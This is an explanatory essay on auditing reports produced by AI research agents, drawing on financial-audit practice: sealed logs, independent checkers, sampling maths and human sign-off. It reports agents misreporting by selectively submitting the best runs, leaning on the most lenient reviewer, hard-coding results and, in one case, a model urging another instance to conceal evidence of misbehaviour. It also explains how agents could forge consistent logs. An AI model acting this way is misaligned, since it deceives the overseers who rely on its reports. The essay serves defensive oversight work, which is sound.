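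The example is invented, but the temptation it illustrates is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", summarises InnovationEval, the case study in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs. The agents had to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain.

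### Could a stranger rerun it?

The PCAOB's test is whether an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow the file. For a technical report, the equivalent reader is an engineer who knows the field but has never spoken to the agent or to the person who gave it the task. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends almost the same test, which is that other researchers should be able to recover the results from the data, scripts and output, without help from the AI system or the original team.

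Software can automate part of this test. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* has a command that rebuilds four figures and a table from stored records and checks that each matches the paper's version byte for byte. Its developers ran the command on a fresh copy of the project, on a computer that couldn't read their other files. This guards against a common failure, in which a program works only because of a file its author forgot to include. But they haven't released the project yet, so readers can't check the result themselves.

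Storing everything would make the record hard to use. *Integrating AI Coding Agents* advises programmers to have software produce just enough output for a reader to interpret the result and any errors. The folder with the 60 training runs in *Into the Unknown* has 141 entries under "audits" alone. An engineer with only an afternoon to review it would need a short guide, like the PCAOB's engagement completion document.

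### When does the file close?

An audit firm has 14 or 45 days to assemble its file. An agent can do so in seconds, so the file can close when the agent issues its report. Closing it means calculating a digest for each item in it, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters a single letter. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which describes a framework for checking AI-produced results, gives an example with a frozen list of claims, a log of events, the raw output of each tool and a list of digests.

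Where the digests are stored matters more than how they are calculated, because an agent that can change a log can also recalculate its digest and replace the old one. The whole collection for this framework is in Zenodo, a public research archive, so a later change to any copy would show up when compared with the archived one.

Corrections can follow the auditors' rule for late additions. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) leaves the first version of its evidence unchanged and puts a proposed correction in a separate, later version, so readers can see both the original and what changed.

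### Who should play the referencer?

The equivalent of GAO's referencer is a checker that didn't work on the run. It should get the run record from the computer system, not from a package the agent prepared.

An agent that writes a report shouldn't choose who checks it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, which disagreed. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The human reviewers rejected both papers.

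The checker's objections belong in the file even if the author overrules them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* plans to publish every independent review word for word, including those in which the reviewer refused to approve a report. It also plans to publish a ledger of claims, including those its evidence does not support. This goes further than the PCAOB, which doesn't generally require auditors to keep review notes.

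### Does recording the links help?

Most of these projects describe how they keep records but don't measure whether the records made their reports more accurate. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026), for example, describes a notebook, shared by people and AI agents, that records where each value came from. The call logs and check reports from its tests are public. O. V. Penkov, a co-author of the paper, owns the company that develops the notebook, so an independent test would be useful.

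The best measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who built XCIENTIST, a research system that records the links as it works. It stores passages from earlier papers word for word, along with the conditions under which each finding held. Before an experiment, it writes a "validation contract" listing the comparisons and files that a claim will need, and separate validators inspect the output before the work moves on. The system keeps failed checks and repairs in the record.

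Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST's claims on three research tasks against those of three other systems. Their main measure combines the claims that the records contradict with those that the records leave unresolved. XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6 to 16.7 per cent, depending on the task and type of link, and was the lowest of the four systems in all nine comparisons.

| System | Links audited | Contradicted by the records | Impossible to settle |
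|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 |

XCIENTIST and EvoScientist each had a confirmed error rate of just under 1 per cent. XCIENTIST's advantage was that a checker could usually reach a verdict.

The team gave GPT-6 Astra web access and had it investigate all 198 unsettled cases further. It found mismatches in 34 of the 172 cases from the other systems, about one in five, but in only one of XCIENTIST's 26. Some cases with incomplete records did contain real errors. In most of the others, the evidence existed and the claim was sound, so a broken pointer is still only weak evidence that a statement is false.

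People then reviewed 20 selected cases and changed the automated label in six. In five of those, they found run records that the automated audit hadn't had. The builders of XCIENTIST also designed the audit, which checked each system on its own claims, and these differed in number and difficulty. The study doesn't show which part of XCIENTIST made the difference.

### A fake log costs almost nothing

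R.K.'s cash papers would be tedious to forge because so many figures have to agree. An agent could write 60 consistent log files in seconds, with believable dates and small random variations. Checking that the contents of a file agree is still a good way to find mistakes, but it no longer works well for detecting dishonesty.

Few agents seem to do this at present, since only two papers in *Into the Unknown* had results typed into the code. But METR reports that OpenAI told it of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An audit procedure that assumes agents don't falsify their logs could fail unnoticed.

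One remedy is to keep the logs where the agent can't change them. The agent in *Beyond Final Scores* kept a good journal of its 15 experiments in Git, the usual software for storing versions of code, noting what it changed and why each time. But a person or agent with full control of a Git project can rewrite its history. Some records in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* are append-only, meaning new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed. Whenever somebody unseals protected material, an entry records it with an institutional signer and a witness.

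Protecting a log secures an entry only after it is recorded. If the agent wrote a program that prints "error: 0.818" whatever happens, the protected log will preserve a false number. An audit file that was false on the day it closed has the same weakness.

Rerunning the work can catch this, especially if the checker also reads the code to confirm that the program calculates what it prints. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* covers a study in which 936 agents produced 936 papers in 12 weeks. In the last week, some of the agents set up their own journal. Its reviews, which included running the code and data, caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

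Reperformance is much weaker at detecting selective reporting. Suppose the new training method in the example fails once in every six runs. A checker who repeats it five times will miss the failure about 40 per cent of the time, since (5/6)⁵ = 0.40, and would need 17 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With the list of runs started, the checker would have seen the failure at once. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) similarly found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good piece of work from an AI coding agent, but ranking different agent set-ups takes tens of runs.

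Some results can't be repeated exactly. The byte-for-byte check in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* starts from stored records of the language models' raw answers. Anyone without those records would have to query the models again and might get different answers. In such cases, the stored log is the only evidence of what happened, so protecting it matters even more.

### How much should a checker read?

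An AI-written report can easily contain 500 statements. Suppose ten are bad and a checker picks 50 at random. Each bad statement has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the checker misses all ten about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰) and finds at least one about 65 per cent of the time. If the checker picks 150 statements, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

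These figures hold only if the checker recognises every bad statement, but reviewers in the audit experiments rarely found more than half of the planted errors. A checker who catches half of the bad statements would find at least one about 40 per cent of the time in a sample of 50 and about 80 per cent of the time in a sample of 150.

A perfect checker who reads 150 statements will find only three of the ten on average, leaving seven in the report. A sample is therefore useful for deciding whether to trust a report or check all of it, but not for correcting it. Even checking every statement would not reveal run B6, because the agent never wrote a statement about it.

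A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of bad statements. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of bad statements get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent do. Testing each checker separately wouldn't reveal the difference, since each would still catch 80 per cent.

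Two copies of one language model, or two models from one developer, are probably closer to the second case. They learned from much the same material and may accept the same wrong sentence. When Claude Opus 5.5 re-graded papers that GPT-6 Astra had already graded, it was more lenient towards every group of agents, especially Anthropic's own. It failed Anthropic's agents on 8.6 percentage points fewer of the criteria than GPT-6 Astra did, compared with 3.8 points fewer for the open-weight models and 2.2 for OpenAI's. With only 30 papers, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

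Checkers of different kinds probably share fewer errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and their rule-based program on 129 numbers that they hadn't used to tune either. Thirty-five lacked the right source. Claude accepted 11 of the 35 and the program accepted six, but both accepted only one, compared with about two if their errors had been unrelated. The counts are small, and the two checks weren't fully separate because the program had picked the evidence that Claude saw. They suggest letting the program approve what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for people to review. That seems sensible, because the program is easy to rerun and anyone can see why it approved a number.

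### Outside auditors without a regulator

METR comes closest to an outside auditor of AI developers' claims, but it has far less power than the PCAOB. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR informally understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

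An outside auditor also needs records to audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews the tests that developers use to measure their models. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported eight new reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch rated one test "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to reach a verdict on the other four. PCAOB inspectors could have demanded the missing records.

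No outside body will be involved in most technical reports, such as the description of a code change inside a company. The company can still copy part of the arrangement by having people who don't depend on the project's success check the reports and control the logs.

### What is a signature worth?

An AI system can't lose a licence or go to prison, so a person usually signs for its work instead. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* states that AI tools are not authors and that the human authors take full responsibility. An AI assistant ran the paper's worked example and drafted the manuscript, which the authors reviewed and revised.

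An engineer can claim full responsibility for a report without having checked most of it. At three minutes a statement, checking 500 statements carefully against their evidence takes 25 hours. An engineer who signs after an hour has checked about 20 of them, and readers can't tell that from the signature.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* is more specific. It lists what its author did personally, including designing each experiment, fixing the rules for judging the results beforehand, withdrawing claims that failed those rules, and accepting or rejecting every change proposed in ten rounds of review. Like the separate initials of a preparer and a reviewer, the list shows readers which parts a person vouches for. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, by contrast, the signers are institutions, and the review records give people's roles but not their names. That protects reviewers'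 privacy, but when a statement turns out to be false, no particular person has to explain why they approved it.

Naming audit partners did not consistently improve audits, so naming the person who signs off on an AI-written report probably won't do much by itself. A name should be more useful if the log also records which files the signer opened and for how long. At BF Borgers, the timing of the sign-offs looked wrong.
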